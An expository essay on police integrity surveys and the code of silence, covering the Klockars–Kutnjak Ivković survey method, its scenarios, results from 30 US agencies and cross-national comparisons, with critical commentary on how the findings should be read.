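# Police integrity surveys and the code of silence: how organizations come to tolerate misconduct

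## What police integrity surveys are for

Police integrity surveys describe cases of misconduct to serving police officers and ask how serious each case is, what discipline it deserves, and whether they would report the colleague responsible. Carl Klockars and Sanja Kutnjak Ivković, two American criminologists, devised the method in 1994. With Maria Haberfeld and many collaborators abroad, they have since used it in more than 20 countries. The surveys measure how much misconduct an agency's officers are willing to tolerate. Researchers settled on this indirect measure because they found it very hard to ask the police directly how much misconduct there is.

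The *code of silence* is the informal norm against reporting a colleague's misconduct. An officer on night patrol who finds a drunk colleague at the wheel of a car in a ditch, drives him home and writes no report is following the code. *For-gain misconduct* is rule-breaking for personal benefit, as when an officer stops a speeding motorist and accepts half the amount of the fine in exchange for not writing a ticket. *Noble-cause misconduct* is rule-breaking meant to serve the purpose of the job, without personal gain, as when an officer arrests two drug dealers, finds heroin on one of them, and reports that both were carrying it so that both will face serious charges.

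Writers on the police do not use these words consistently. In *The Measurement of Police Integrity*, Klockars, Kutnjak Ivkovich and colleagues (2000) define corruption as the abuse of police authority for gain. This excludes the false heroin report, although much of the literature calls such acts "noble cause corruption". (American government reports spell Kutnjak Ivković's name "Ivkovich".) Some misconduct fits neither category well. An officer who warns an old friend about a felony warrant instead of arresting him is seeking neither money nor justice.

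### Why misconduct is hard to study directly

Much police work takes place in private settings, out of supervisors' sight, and the witnesses are often people a court would be slow to believe. When a motorist bribes an officer, neither has a reason to complain because both benefit. Most incidents therefore go unrecorded. Klockars and colleagues conclude that official data on corruption are best read as a measure of an agency's anticorruption activity. A department that records forty cases in a year may have forty corrupt officers and a diligent investigations bureau, or four hundred corrupt officers and a lax one.

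Official records can greatly understate police corruption. In the early 1970s, the Knapp Commission in New York and the Pennsylvania Crime Commission in Philadelphia found widespread and systematic corruption in the departments they examined. Yet *Measuring Police Integrity Across the World* (Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld, 2015) reports that in departments like these, fewer than one officer in a thousand was arrested or tried for corruption in any given year.

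Officers have reasons not to answer direct questions about misconduct. They risk discipline or prosecution if they talk about their own, and ostracism if they talk about other people's. In a study published in 1990, L. E. Fabrizio surveyed participants at the FBI's academy, who were experienced officers from police agencies across the United States. Most of the questions were about their time there, but some were about misconduct. The officers were generally eager to answer the other questions, but Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld report that not one would give an example of graft or corruption in his or her own agency. Since the officers came from all over the country, it is more likely that they withheld examples than that they had none.

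Police unions and departments sometimes prevent researchers from surveying officers. In the early 1990s the US Bureau of Justice Statistics funded a study of police ethics in Ohio, then extended it to Illinois and Pennsylvania. The Fraternal Order of Police, a police union, encouraged its Pennsylvania members not to take part, and the researchers dropped the study there. The union's Chicago lodge also objected, and the Chicago Police Department declined to participate, so the Illinois study went ahead without the state's largest city. *Illinois Municipal Officers' Perceptions of Police Ethics* (Martin 1994) estimates that this excluded about half of the state's full-time municipal police. Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld say a quarter, apparently because they count every police officer in Illinois and not only municipal ones.

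Direct questions can still work. Among the officers whom Martin could reach in the rest of Illinois, 83.4 percent completed the questionnaire, 861 people in all, and many were frank about what they had seen in the past year. About 20 percent said they had seen an officer use more force than necessary, and 6.7 percent had seen one falsify an arrest report. Only 0.1 percent, or one person, reported seeing an officer accept payment to overlook illegal activity. Bribery may have been that rare in the towns of Illinois, or officers who had seen it may have chosen not to say so, and the figures don't show which. They also don't give the number of incidents, since several officers may have seen the same beating.

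Klockars and Kutnjak Ivković avoided this difficulty by asking officers for opinions about an imaginary colleague instead of asking about real events. The answers incriminate nobody, but they still show whether an officer knows the rule, how serious the officer thinks the breach is, and what the officer expects would happen to someone who committed it. Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld report that such questions seldom meet the resistance that direct ones do. Still, some American agencies refused to take part in the first large survey by Klockars and colleagues, despite assurances that respondents would stay anonymous and that the questions concerned only opinions.

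### Bad apples and organizations

The choice to ask about opinions also reflects a view of what causes misconduct. In the 1970s most American police administrators held what critics call the "bad apple" theory, which attributes corruption to character defects in individual officers and assumes the rest of the force is sound. Its remedies are to screen applicants carefully, watch for unsuitable officers who are hired anyway, and remove them before they corrupt their colleagues. This approach has not died out. Boes, Chandler and Timm (1997), for instance, considered using personality measures to identify corruption-prone officers in *Police Integrity*.

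The Knapp and Pennsylvania commissions thought the bad-apple theory was itself one of the main obstacles to reform, and so did the Mollen Commission, which investigated the New York police again in the early 1990s. A chief who assumes that only a few officers are responsible for misconduct has no reason to investigate further after dismissing them. The theory also has trouble explaining why corruption persists in some American cities and not others. Klockars and his co-authors observed that places such as New Orleans and Key West have had corrupt police more or less continuously, while Milwaukee and Kansas City have equally long records of integrity. A defender of the theory would have to say that some cities keep hiring the wrong people for generations. That is possible if their screening stays poor, but then the explanation is how the department is run.

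The rival account begins with the policing scholar Herman Goldstein, who argued in the mid-1970s that corruption has organizational causes. Klockars and Kutnjak Ivković built on his work to develop a theory of misconduct with four dimensions.

The first is how administrators make the agency's rules, how officers learn them, and whether officers support them. American departments differ a good deal over small matters like free meals and off-duty jobs, and supervisors may quietly allow what their department forbids on paper. In Philadelphia, the Pennsylvania commission found that the commander of internal affairs and the head of the police academy could not agree on the proper guideline, so a new recruit could hardly be expected to know it.

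The second is internal control, which covers whatever the agency does to prevent, detect and punish misconduct, such as ethics classes, complaint investigations and integrity tests. In an integrity test, investigators stage a temptation and see what the officer does.

The third dimension is the code of silence and the agency's efforts to curtail it. Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld hold that every police agency develops some such code because of its semi-military organization, so agencies differ mainly in how strong the code is and how much misconduct it protects. The code may cover free coffee and small discounts in one department and theft in another. It can also vary between precincts in a large department.

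The fourth factor is the surrounding society. Police who work among honest officials, and for a public that expects honesty, should be more honest themselves. Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld allow for exceptions. A determined leader may build a clean agency in a corrupt environment, as they say J. Edgar Hoover did at the FBI. A corrupt agency in a society of high integrity should not stay corrupt indefinitely, because the public will force an inquiry and then reform, and they cite New York as an example. New York seems to me too weak an example to support such a confident prediction, because the Knapp Commission described a very strong code of silence there in 1972 and, after reforms, the Mollen Commission found a very strong one again in 1994.

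The organizational account is also incomplete, because it does little to explain why some officers take bribes while others in the same precinct, under the same rules and the same sergeant, do not. Under either account, internal control includes removing the officers who do. The accounts differ mainly over what a good agency looks like. To a bad-apple theorist, it has removed its morally defective officers and watches for new ones, while to Klockars and colleagues, it has a culture that is highly intolerant of corruption. They add that their version is much easier to study, since a questionnaire can measure intolerance and nobody has a good way to count morally defective officers. This is a sound reason to do the research, but it is not evidence that the theory is true.

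### The definition of police integrity

The surveys try to measure police integrity, which Klockars and colleagues define as "the normative inclination among police to resist temptations to abuse the rights and privileges ...". Nearly every phrase in this definition is deliberate, and Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld discuss them in turn.

*Normative* means that integrity is a belief about how officers ought to behave. This belief is an attitude when one person holds it and becomes a norm when a group shares it. Integrity competes with other norms, including loyalty, gratitude and mercy, and an officer deciding whether to report a friend may feel bound by all of them.

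An *inclination to resist* does not guarantee resistance, just as people who believe in honesty sometimes lie. An officer with no scruples may also behave perfectly for years out of fear of getting caught or lack of opportunity. Belief and conduct are related, but each may influence the other, since people also adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done.

The word *police* was chosen over "police officers" or "police agencies" so that the term could apply to a single officer, a shift or a whole department. Honesty may have a different explanation at each level. An officer's honesty is a question of psychology, while a department's has more to do with its history and politics.

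Financial gain is the most obvious of the *temptations*, but the wish to see a guilty man convicted is another, and an agency might be good at resisting one and bad at resisting the other. *Abuse* is clear in severe cases but disputed in mild ones, where officers may make excuses or deny that any abuse took place. The *rights and privileges of their occupation* make the temptations unusual because police have wide discretion and are allowed to use force, often with no reliable witness present.

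The definition describes a norm rather than conduct, which limits what anyone can conclude from a survey. Klockars and colleagues say that their results neither measure the extent of corruption in an agency nor identify its corrupt officers. A department could score well and still employ several officers who steal, if most of their colleagues disapproved of theft.

According to Klockars, Ivković and Haberfeld (2006), because everyone is in favour of integrity, using the word drew police into discussions of abuse and corruption that they would be reluctant to have in almost any other terms. But officers who feel obliged to favour integrity may also give the answer that sounds best, which could work against the research.

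### Two kinds of tolerance

An agency can tolerate misconduct in two ways. Its officers may not see the act as wrong, though perhaps they once did, or they may know it is wrong and say nothing.

Officers can stay silent about misconduct without approving of it, as Michael Dowd's colleagues did. Dowd, a New York officer, dealt drugs and made so much money at it that he forgot to collect his police pay. Neither his fellow officers nor his supervisors ever reported him, yet the Mollen Commission found that officers around him had silently hoped the department would get rid of him.

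Survey answers can separate the two conditions, because the questionnaire asks about seriousness and about reporting separately, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In one large department with a long history of scandal, which Klockars and colleagues call Agency 23, officers gave the bribe from a speeding motorist an average of 4.78 for seriousness, close to the maximum. Their average for willingness to report it was 3.02, about the middle of the scale. These officers had not lost sight of the wrong. For free meals and small gifts from merchants the same officers averaged 2.85 for seriousness and 1.75 for reporting, and here much of the silence may simply reflect a belief that there was not much to report. (A single survey cannot tell whether officers have *stopped* minding free meals or never minded them. For that one needs the same questions again some years later.)

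Anyone who wants to change an agency needs to know whether its officers see nothing wrong with an act or disapprove of it but keep quiet. Officers who see nothing wrong need to be persuaded that the act is wrong, and a confidential telephone line will not help because they have no complaint to make. Those who already disapprove need a way to speak without losing their friends or their career, which an ethics lecture does not provide.

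There is a middle ground between these, where officers know that a colleague has broken a rule but think he had a good reason. Fieldwork for the National Institute of Justice's *Enhancing Police Integrity* (2005) found that officers treated the same breach differently depending on its cause. They willingly covered for a colleague who slept on duty because a sick child had kept him awake, but did so reluctantly if he was sleeping off a party. The officer who writes the false heroin report may well expect willing protection, since he too can claim a good reason.

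## The questionnaire and the first study of 30 American agencies

The first police integrity questionnaire has 11 scenarios, each one to five sentences long and followed by the same seven questions. Klockars and colleagues looked for misconduct that is common, plausible and easy to understand without much background. They based some scenarios on similar earlier studies (Janet Fishman had asked police officers about invented corruption cases in 1978) and others on their own experience.

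### The 11 scenarios

In the mildest scenario, an officer sells and installs alarms and locks in his time off. In another, an officer regularly accepts free meals and cigarettes from merchants on his beat, without asking for them. In a third, local businesses give food and liquor at holidays to an officer who is popular in the community.

In other scenarios the officer gives something in return. A supervisor offers an officer who is a good mechanic the holidays off if he will tune up the supervisor's car. An officer sends the owners of damaged cars to a particular body shop, which pays him 5 percent of each repair bill. Another finds a bar still serving half an hour after closing time and accepts a couple of free drinks instead of reporting it. The bribe from the speeding motorist is another example.

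In one of the two thefts, an officer hands in a lost wallet but keeps the cash, about a day's pay. In the other, an officer searching a jewelry shop after a burglary pockets a watch worth two days' pay and reports that it was stolen in the burglary.

One of the last two scenarios is the officer who drives his drunk colleague home from the ditch. In the other, two officers chase a man who was trying to break into a car, wrestle him to the ground and, once they have him under control, punch him in the stomach for running away.

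Respondents must assume that the officer in each scenario has five years' service, a satisfactory work record and no history of disciplinary problems. They therefore cannot excuse him as a recruit who did not know the rule, or condemn him as someone who was always in trouble. However, the answers apply only to colleagues of this kind, and the survey does not show whether officers would be quicker to report someone with a bad reputation.

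The questionnaire states every sum of money relative to something else, such as a day's pay or the amount of the fine. *Studying Police Misconduct and Police Integrity*, the opening chapter of Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld's 2015 book, explains that a bribe stated in dollars would look trivial in one country and enormous in another. A few details still had to be changed for some countries. Researchers in Pakistan replaced the cars with motorbikes because police officers there typically do not own cars. In Poland, where bars have no clearly defined closing time, the bartender serves drinks to minors instead.

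Klockars and colleagues say that personal gain motivates the misconduct in every scenario except the beating. The archive record of the data, Klockars (2005), *Police Corruption in Thirty Agencies in the United States, 1997*, instead lists nine scenarios of corruption, one of excessive force, and the off-duty business, which some agencies permit. Neither classification fits the scenario of the drunk colleague well, because the officer who drives him home gains nothing. When researchers ask whether respondents would report that officer, they are asking whether respondents would report someone for not reporting a colleague.

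### The seven questions

After each scenario the respondent answers these questions:

1. How serious do you consider this behavior to be? (1, not at all serious, to 5, very serious)
2. How serious do most officers in your agency consider it? (same scale)
3. Would your agency regard it as a violation of official policy? (1, definitely not, to 5, definitely yes)
4. If an officer in your agency did this and the agency found out, what discipline *should* follow? (1, none; 2, verbal reprimand; 3, written reprimand; 4, suspension without pay; 5, demotion; 6, dismissal)
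5. What discipline *would* follow? (same scale)
6. Would you report a fellow officer who did this? (1, definitely not, to 5, definitely yes)
7. Would most officers in your agency report him? (same scale)

Six of these questions form pairs, and a chief can learn from the gap between the answers in each pair. An officer may think a practice is serious but believe that his colleagues don't, or may expect a penalty that he thinks is excessive. Question 3, which is unpaired, tests whether officers know the rules. It affects how to read the other answers, because an officer who believes his department allows free meals isn't covering anything up if he would not report them.

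The reporting questions do not specify whether the officer would report to his sergeant or to internal affairs, whether he could do so anonymously, or whether anyone else saw what happened. Two officers who both answer 3 may therefore have quite different situations in mind. The questionnaire also has no questions about officers' reasons, so researchers have to look elsewhere to explain why officers would keep quiet.

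### How researchers turn the answers into findings

Disciplinary fairness comes from questions 4 and 5. For each officer and each scenario, the researchers subtract the discipline that the officer expects from the discipline that the officer thinks right:

*disciplinary fairness = "should receive" − "would receive"*

If an officer thinks the man who drove his drunk colleague home deserves a written reprimand (3) but expects the department to suspend him (4), the score is 3 − 4 = −1, and the researchers record that this officer considers the discipline too harsh. A respondent who would dismiss the watch thief (6) but expects only a suspension (4) scores +2, which means the respondent considers the discipline too lenient, and a score of zero means the respondent considers it fair.

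Only the sign of the score matters, because the numbers only rank the penalties. Klockars and colleagues therefore do not treat +2 as twice as lenient as +1. One step on the scale is the difference between a spoken and a written reprimand, while another is the difference between demotion and dismissal.

They do publish average discipline scores, which need careful reading for the same reason. Officers most often said that stealing from the wallet deserved dismissal, but milder answers from others pulled the average down to 5.09, close to the score for demotion.

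The researchers conclude that officers in an agency would report a behavior if more than half answer 4 or 5, and that they would not if more than half answer 1 or 2. If 45 percent answer 4 or 5, 35 percent answer 1 or 2 and 20 percent answer 3, the agency falls into neither group. A finding that no majority would report a theft therefore does not mean that a majority would keep quiet about it.

### What 3,235 officers answered

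Klockars, Ivkovich and colleagues (1997) published the full study, together with a parallel survey in Croatia, in *Measurement of Police Integrity, Final Report*. The American part covers 3,235 officers in 30 agencies. About 63 percent worked in patrol or traffic units, one in five was a supervisor, and on average they had served for just over ten years. The figures below come from the shorter report of 2000 and exclude the 2.2 percent of respondents who said at the end that they had not answered honestly.

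| Scenario | Seriousness (own view) | Willingness to report | Expected peer reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free meals and small gifts | 2.60 | 1.94 | 1.82 |
| Covering up a colleague's drunk-driving accident | 3.03 | 2.34 | 2.28 |
| Punching a car thief after a chase | 4.05 | 3.39 | 3.07 |
| Free drinks for ignoring a late bar | 4.54 | 3.73 | 3.47 |
| Bribe from a speeding motorist | 4.92 | 4.19 | 3.92 |
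| Stealing a watch at a burglary scene | 4.95 | 4.54 | 4.34 |

Most officers said they would not report four of the 11 cases: the off-duty security business, the free meals, the holiday gifts and the cover-up of the drunk-driving accident. A majority said they would report each of the other seven. The security business differs from the other three unreported cases because most respondents said it did not violate their agency's policy, and they rated its seriousness at only 1.46 on average.

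Officers were more divided over the cover-up than the averages show. When asked what discipline it deserved, they most often chose suspension without pay, so a sizable group evidently thought it deserved a real penalty, whether or not they would have reported it themselves. The average answer was 2.81, close to a written reprimand, and Klockars and colleagues group the cover-up with the cases that officers thought deserved little or no discipline.

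Officers mostly expected the discipline they thought was right. In seven scenarios, an overwhelming majority considered the expected discipline fair. In the other four (the free meals, the holiday gifts, the cover-up and the beating), more than 20 percent thought it would be too harsh. Officers seem to have suspected that the supervisor who wanted his car tuned up would be treated a little too leniently because he was a boss. On average, they thought he deserved 3.59 and would get 3.43, the widest gap in that direction for any scenario.

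On every scenario except the security business, officers rated their own willingness to report above that of their colleagues. For the traffic bribe, the averages were 4.19 and 3.92. The colleagues were largely the same people who took the survey, so the two averages should have been about equal if everyone had answered truthfully and judged the others correctly. Either officers overstated their own willingness or they underestimated their colleagues'. If they underestimated it, some would keep quiet for fear of being the only one to report, even though others were willing to report too.

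Klockars and colleagues emphasize that the 11 scenarios rank in nearly the same order on all six paired questions. No scenario moves by more than one place between the ranking by average seriousness and the ranking by average willingness to report, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers conclude that all six questions measure one thing, the degree of intolerance for corruption.

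The correlation does not fully support that conclusion. It shows that officers consider theft worse than free meals and are more willing to report it, but not how willing they are to report any misconduct. Officers in two agencies could rank all 11 scenarios in the same order even if most officers in one would report a thief and most in the other would not.

### Ranking the agencies

Klockars and colleagues compared the agencies using a points system. For the seriousness of free meals, for example, they ranked the 30 agencies by their average answer and gave 3 points to each of the ten highest, 2 to each of the middle ten and 1 to each of the ten lowest. Over all 11 scenarios, an agency could collect between 11 and 33 points for seriousness. They did the same for the other five paired questions. The published table then gives each agency a single 3, 2 or 1 on each of the six questions and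 adds these up, so totals run from 6 to 18.

Seven agencies tied for first place with a score of 18, and two shared last place with a score of 6. The researchers later used the ranking to choose three highly placed agencies for the fieldwork that the National Institute of Justice published in 2005.

They deliberately kept the scoring system coarse. They could have given each agency up to 30 points for its exact place on every question and every scenario, on a scale running up to 1,980. (They give its lowest point as 330, but an agency that came last on all 66 comparisons would score 66.) Such a scale would have turned small and mostly meaningless differences in averages into large differences in rank. For example, the whole sample rated the seriousness of the traffic bribe at an average of 4.92 out of 5, and even Agency 23, which had a long history of scandal, averaged 4.78. With 30 agencies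 so close together, a few careless answers could move a department up or down by ten places.

The coarse system reduces this problem but does not remove it. The tenth and eleventh agencies on a question may differ by a hundredth of a point, yet one gets a 3 and the other a 2. The ranking is also relative, so ten agencies must land in the bottom third on every comparison, even if all 30 are excellent or all are dreadful.

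Adding the six questions together also hides differences in how an agency's officers answered each one. Agency 26 ranked in the top third for how seriously its officers regarded misconduct but in the bottom third for their willingness to report it. Agency 16 ranked in the bottom third for seriousness and the middle third for reporting. Officers in Agency 21 expected some of the most severe discipline in the sample, yet the agency ranked in the bottom third for both seriousness and reporting.

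Agency 21 is some evidence against the idea that strict punishment alone will produce officers who disapprove of misconduct and report it. But it is only one agency, and its chief may have become strict because the department was in trouble. The points system also gave agencies a higher score when their officers expected harsher discipline, and Agency 21 earned three of its nine points that way.

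### Agency 2 and Agency 23

Klockars and colleagues compared two large municipal departments, Agency 2 and Agency 23, to show how much departments can differ. Agency 2 has a national reputation for integrity, welcomes researchers, and ranked eighth with 17 points out of 18. Agency 23, which a local newspaper once called "the most corrupt police department in the country", scored 7 points and tied for 24th with four others, so six other agencies did as badly or worse.

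The reputations of these two departments match their rankings, which is some evidence that the questionnaire measures something real. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had not chosen the pair themselves. They do not report how well the reputations of the other 28 agencies match their rankings.

The table shows officers' own views in both departments, with Agency 2 first in each pair. Seriousness and willingness to report are scored from 1 to 5, and deserved discipline from 1 to 6.

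| Scenario | Seriousness | Deserved discipline | Willingness to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-duty security business | 1.57 / 1.36 | 1.47 / 1.24 | 1.57 / 1.22 |
| Free meals and small gifts | 3.04 / 2.85 | 2.50 / 2.31 | 2.42 / 1.75 |
| Holiday gifts | 3.07 / 2.79 | 2.73 / 2.59 | 2.74 / 2.05 |
| Covering up a drunk-driving accident | 3.16 / 2.68 | 2.85 / 2.57 | 2.67 / 2.03 |
| Supervisor trading holidays for a tune-up | 4.16 / 4.05 | 3.58 / 3.51 | 3.68 / 2.66 |
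| Punching a car thief | 4.45 / 3.49 | 3.97 / 3.15 | 4.02 / 2.53 |
| Body-shop kickback | 4.58 / 4.02 | 4.41 / 3.74 | 4.38 / 2.71 |
| Free drinks for ignoring a late bar | 4.68 / 3.77 | 4.10 / 3.17 | 4.21 / 2.48 |
| Cash from a lost wallet | 4.94 / 4.55 | 5.42 / 4.13 | 4.74 / 2.95 |
| Bribe from a speeding motorist | 4.94 / 4.78 | 5.02 / 4.44 | 4.67 / 3.02 |
| Watch from a burglary scene | 4.97 / 4.79 | 5.85 / 4.90 | 4.92 / 3.36 |

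Officers in the two departments rate the traffic bribe about equally serious (4.94 and 4.78), but their willingness to report it differs widely (4.67 and 3.02), a gap about ten times as large. The results for the stolen watch are almost the same. In Agency 2, a majority said they would report the misconduct in seven of the 11 cases, but in Agency 23 there was no case in which a majority said so.

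Officers in Agency 23 disapproved of the bribe and knew that their colleagues did too. Their estimates of how seriously most officers in the department regarded the bribe averaged 4.60, but their estimates of how likely their peers were to report it averaged 2.90. They were describing a department in which nearly everyone condemns bribery but officers cannot be relied on to report a colleague who takes a bribe.

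The seriousness scores may hide a real difference between the two departments, because the scale stops at 5 and both scored near the top. On the discipline scale, which has more room, Agency 2 averaged 5.02 for the bribe and Agency 23 averaged 4.44. For the watch, the averages were 5.85 and 4.90. Officers in Agency 23 may therefore have condemned these acts somewhat less than their seriousness scores suggest.

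The case of the supervisor with the car avoids this problem, because neither agency scored near the top of either scale. Officers in the two agencies did not differ significantly on how serious his behavior was (4.16 and 4.05) or on what discipline he deserved (3.58 and 3.51), but their willingness to report him differed by a full point (3.68 and 2.66). This is probably the study's clearest case of silence without approval. However, reporting a supervisor is riskier than reporting an equal, and officers in Agency 23 may have had more reason to fear retaliation by a supervisor.

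Disapproval does vary between the agencies in other scenarios. Officers in Agency 23 rated the seriousness of the beating at 3.49 and the free drinks at the bar at 3.77, both almost a full point below the ratings in Agency 2. They may stay silent about these acts partly because they consider them less serious.

Officers in Agency 23 also don't seem to have kept quiet mainly to save a colleague's job. Officers in Agency 2 expected dismissal for the four most serious cases, while those in Agency 23 expected it only for the stolen watch. Reporting a colleague for emptying a lost wallet would probably end that colleague's career in Agency 2, yet officers there were far more willing to do it than officers in Agency 23. Light discipline may even discourage reporting, since the thief will be back at work in a few weeks and will know who reported him. The survey cannot confirm this, because nobody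 asked officers why they would keep quiet.

Disciplinary fairness reveals little on its own, because it doesn't measure how severe the penalties are. In the wallet case, officers in Agency 2 thought on average that the thief should get 5.42 and would get 5.24, which is between demotion and dismissal. In Agency 23 the averages were 4.13 and 4.25, close to a suspension. The two agencies look much alike on fairness because, in each, the average penalty officers expected was close to the average they thought right.

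The supervisor scenario is again an exception, the only one in which officers in Agency 2 expected milder discipline than officers in Agency 23 did (3.24 against 3.52). Although Agency 2 had a national reputation for integrity, its officers thought the supervisor would receive less discipline than he deserved.

Officers in Agency 2, the model department, may have known which answer looked good. The reporting they expected from colleagues offers a partial check, since an officer has less reason to flatter his colleagues than himself. In Agency 2, officers' own willingness to report the bribe averaged 4.67 and the reporting they expected from colleagues averaged 4.23, so there may have been some self-flattery. In Agency 23, the averages were 3.02 for themselves and 2.90 for colleagues. The departments still differ by 1.33 points on the answers about colleagues alone.

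Agency 2 also has a code of silence. Few of its officers would report free meals, holiday gifts or the cover-up of the drunk-driving accident. Klockars and colleagues describe the code there as "under control", meaning that it covers minor offenses but not serious ones.

Klockars and his co-authors' description of Agency 23 may be too bleak. In a 2004 book quoted in *Studying Police Misconduct and Police Integrity*, they wrote that an officer there could take a bribe or steal "without much worry" that colleagues would expose him. They contrasted him with an officer in St. Petersburg, presumably the city in Florida and presumably Agency 2. But Agency 23's average of 3.36 for the stolen watch is possible only if at least 18 percent of its officers answered 4 or 5, and the true share may have been close to half. In the sample as a whole, the beating had almost the same average, 3.39, and a majority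 of officers said they would report it.

Even if only 18 percent of officers would report the theft, there would be about a 55 percent chance that at least one of four colleagues who saw an officer take the watch would report him. This assumes that each colleague decides alone and does what he told the researchers he would do, and neither assumption is safe. Four officers who have just seen a theft will probably talk it over first, and they may well agree to follow the code of silence. Still, some officers may report a theft even in a department where most would not.

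### Who took part

The 30 agencies are not a representative sample of American police departments, and Klockars and colleagues do not claim they are. The researchers surveyed agencies willing to let them in. The sample has no state police, only one sheriff's agency and one county police agency, and too many departments from the Northeast. It includes no agencies from the West, the Northwest or the Midwest.

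The researchers suspect that some agencies refused to take part because they were afraid of revealing something improper. Their absence would make the sample look better than American agencies overall. But the sample also includes some seriously troubled departments, because senior officers and union officials there had enough influence to arrange participation. Nobody knows how far these two effects offset each other.

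In each agency that agreed, a liaison officer from the department handed out the questionnaires and collected them from officers willing to fill them in. Klockars gives the response rate as 55.5 percent. Those who declined may have been busier, more suspicious or more loyal to the code than those who answered, so their views could differ.

Large departments dominate the averages for the whole sample, since about 60 percent of respondents worked in agencies with more than 500 sworn officers and only 93 respondents worked in agencies with fewer than 25. Each agency counts equally in the ranking, however, so a very small department's position depends on the answers of at most 24 people and could change with one or two new recruits.

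The national averages are therefore best read as the views of these 3,235 officers. The comparison between Agency 2 and Agency 23 depends less on which regions took part, because both are large city departments whose officers answered the same questions. It could still mislead if the officers who declined in one department differed from those who declined in the other, but they would have to differ greatly to account for a gap of more than a point and a half.

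A department's average can also hide large differences within it. Hickman, Piquero and colleagues (2016), in *Expanding the measurement of police integrity*, repeated the approach with 499 officers in Philadelphia and found that willingness to report varied significantly between police districts. Agency 23's average of 3.02 for the traffic bribe could therefore combine districts where most officers would report it with others where hardly anyone would.

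## The code of silence compared across countries

Klockars and Kutnjak Ivković compared two countries from the start, Croatia and the United States. In 1995, when Croatia was still at war, 1,649 officers at 41 Croatian police stations answered the original 11 scenarios. Klockars and colleagues compared their answers with those of the 3,235 American officers. Officers in the two countries largely agreed on which acts were worse. But the Croatians took misconduct less seriously overall and expected milder discipline for it, and their code of silence was stronger.

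The Croatian officers were a representative national sample, while the American officers came only from agencies that agreed to take part. If the more troubled American departments tended to refuse, the real difference between the two countries was smaller than the published one.

### Fourteen countries

Klockars, Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld extended the comparison in a 2004 volume, *The Contours of Police Integrity*. It covers Austria, Canada, Croatia, Finland, Hungary, Japan, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Poland, Slovenia, South Africa, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Officers in almost every country again ranked the scenarios in a similar order, and their willingness to report misconduct varied more between countries than their other answers did.

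According to results quoted by Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld, officers in five of the 14 countries were not very likely to report any of the 11 incidents. In nine countries, officers would not be certain to report a colleague who took a bribe from a speeding motorist. No officer in any of the countries could be sure that colleagues would report him for striking a prisoner or for taking free drinks to ignore a bar that stayed open late.

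The 2004 volume singles out Croatia, Hungary, Pakistan, Poland and South Africa, presumably the same five countries, and describes the code there as so strong that officers were in effect estimating how *unwilling* their colleagues were to report. But "not very likely" is a demanding standard, and as with Agency 23, a low average could still include a sizable minority who would report a theft.

Kutnjak Ivković, Cajner Mraović and Borovec (2016) describe a comparison of police integrity in the 14 countries with the Corruption Perceptions Index. The campaign group Transparency International uses this index to score countries on how free of corruption their public sectors appear to be. Police in countries near the top of the index showed much higher integrity than police in countries in the middle or at the bottom.

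The scenario of the drunk colleague in the ditch was an exception to the common order, ranking among the most serious cases in three countries and among the least serious in four. Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues attribute this to different attitudes toward drunk driving. Where people regard driving home drunk as minor, an officer who covers for a drunk driver may not feel that he is hiding anything serious.

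### Ten countries and a wider range of misconduct

The 2015 volume by Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld uses a second questionnaire, which covers more than personal gain. Of its 11 scenarios, five concern corruption, four concern excessive force, one is the false heroin report, and one is the officer who warns a friend about a felony warrant. Each scenario is followed by the same questions as in the first questionnaire.

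In the most serious case, an officer who has just returned to duty after being severely beaten approaches a man in a dimly lit alley. The man throws a gym bag at the officer and runs, and the officer shoots him dead from behind. The man turns out to be unarmed. In another case, a man gives a female officer a black eye in a bar fight, and her partner later punches him hard in the kidney while he is handcuffed.

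The table gives officers' average willingness to report seven of the 11 scenarios, again on the scale from 1 to 5. The last column is the plain average over every scenario that each country's officers answered.

| Country | Theft at a burglary scene | Unjustified shooting | False heroin report | Body-shop kickback | Punching a prisoner | Drunk-driving cover-up | Free meals and gifts | All scenarios |
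|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.83 | 4.89 | 4.71 | 4.69 | 3.98 | 4.10 | 3.35 | 4.18 |
| South Africa | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.07 | 3.68 | 3.80 | 3.47 | 3.61 | 3.87 |
| United States | 4.65 | 4.79 | 4.59 | 4.15 | 3.79 | 3.07 | 2.39 | 3.79 |
| Estonia | 4.41 | 4.39 | 4.20 | 3.66 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.14 | 3.71 |
| Slovenia | 4.60 | 4.42 | 4.14 | 4.06 | 3.16 | 2.27 | 2.76 | 3.58 |
| Croatia | 4.11 | 4.09 | 3.78 | 3.66 | 2.49 | 2.43 | 2.84 | 3.29 |
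| Armenia | 3.83 | 3.93 | 3.71 | 3.12 | 2.91 | 2.70 | 2.97 | 3.25 |
| Thailand | 4.27 | 3.84 | 3.75 | 2.35 | 2.88 | 1.92 | 1.26 | 2.91 |
| South Korea | 3.57 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 3.19 | 2.20 | 2.41 | 2.36 | 2.79 |
| Russia | 1.78 | 2.87 | 1.01 | 1.28 | not asked | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.62 |

A country's rank depends heavily on the scenario. American officers rank second for the theft and seventh for the free meals. Thai officers rank sixth for the theft, ahead of the Croatians, and last for the free meals. Kutnjak Ivković and Haberfeld therefore sort the countries into four broad groups. The code is weakest in Australia, Estonia, Slovenia, South Africa and the United States, somewhat stronger in Armenia, Croatia and Thailand, probably stronger again in South Korea, and by far the strongest in Russia.

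Officers in the nine countries other than Russia again largely agreed on which scenarios they were more willing to report, and each country's ranking correlates strongly with those of the other eight. They were most willing to report the theft and the shooting, followed in most countries by the false report.

They differed much more over what would happen to the culprit. The next table gives the percentage who expected their agency to dismiss him. Its last column gives the percentage who expected no discipline for accepting free meals.

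| Country | Theft: dismissal | Shooting: dismissal | False report: dismissal | Kickback: dismissal | Free meals: no discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 69.2 | 75.3 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 5.8 |
| South Africa | 49.4 | 42.8 | 32.1 | 24.7 | 12.4 |
| United States | 67.7 | 78.7 | 61.2 | 34.5 | 19.9 |
| Estonia | 83.5 | 70.6 | 55.0 | 60.6 | 15.6 |
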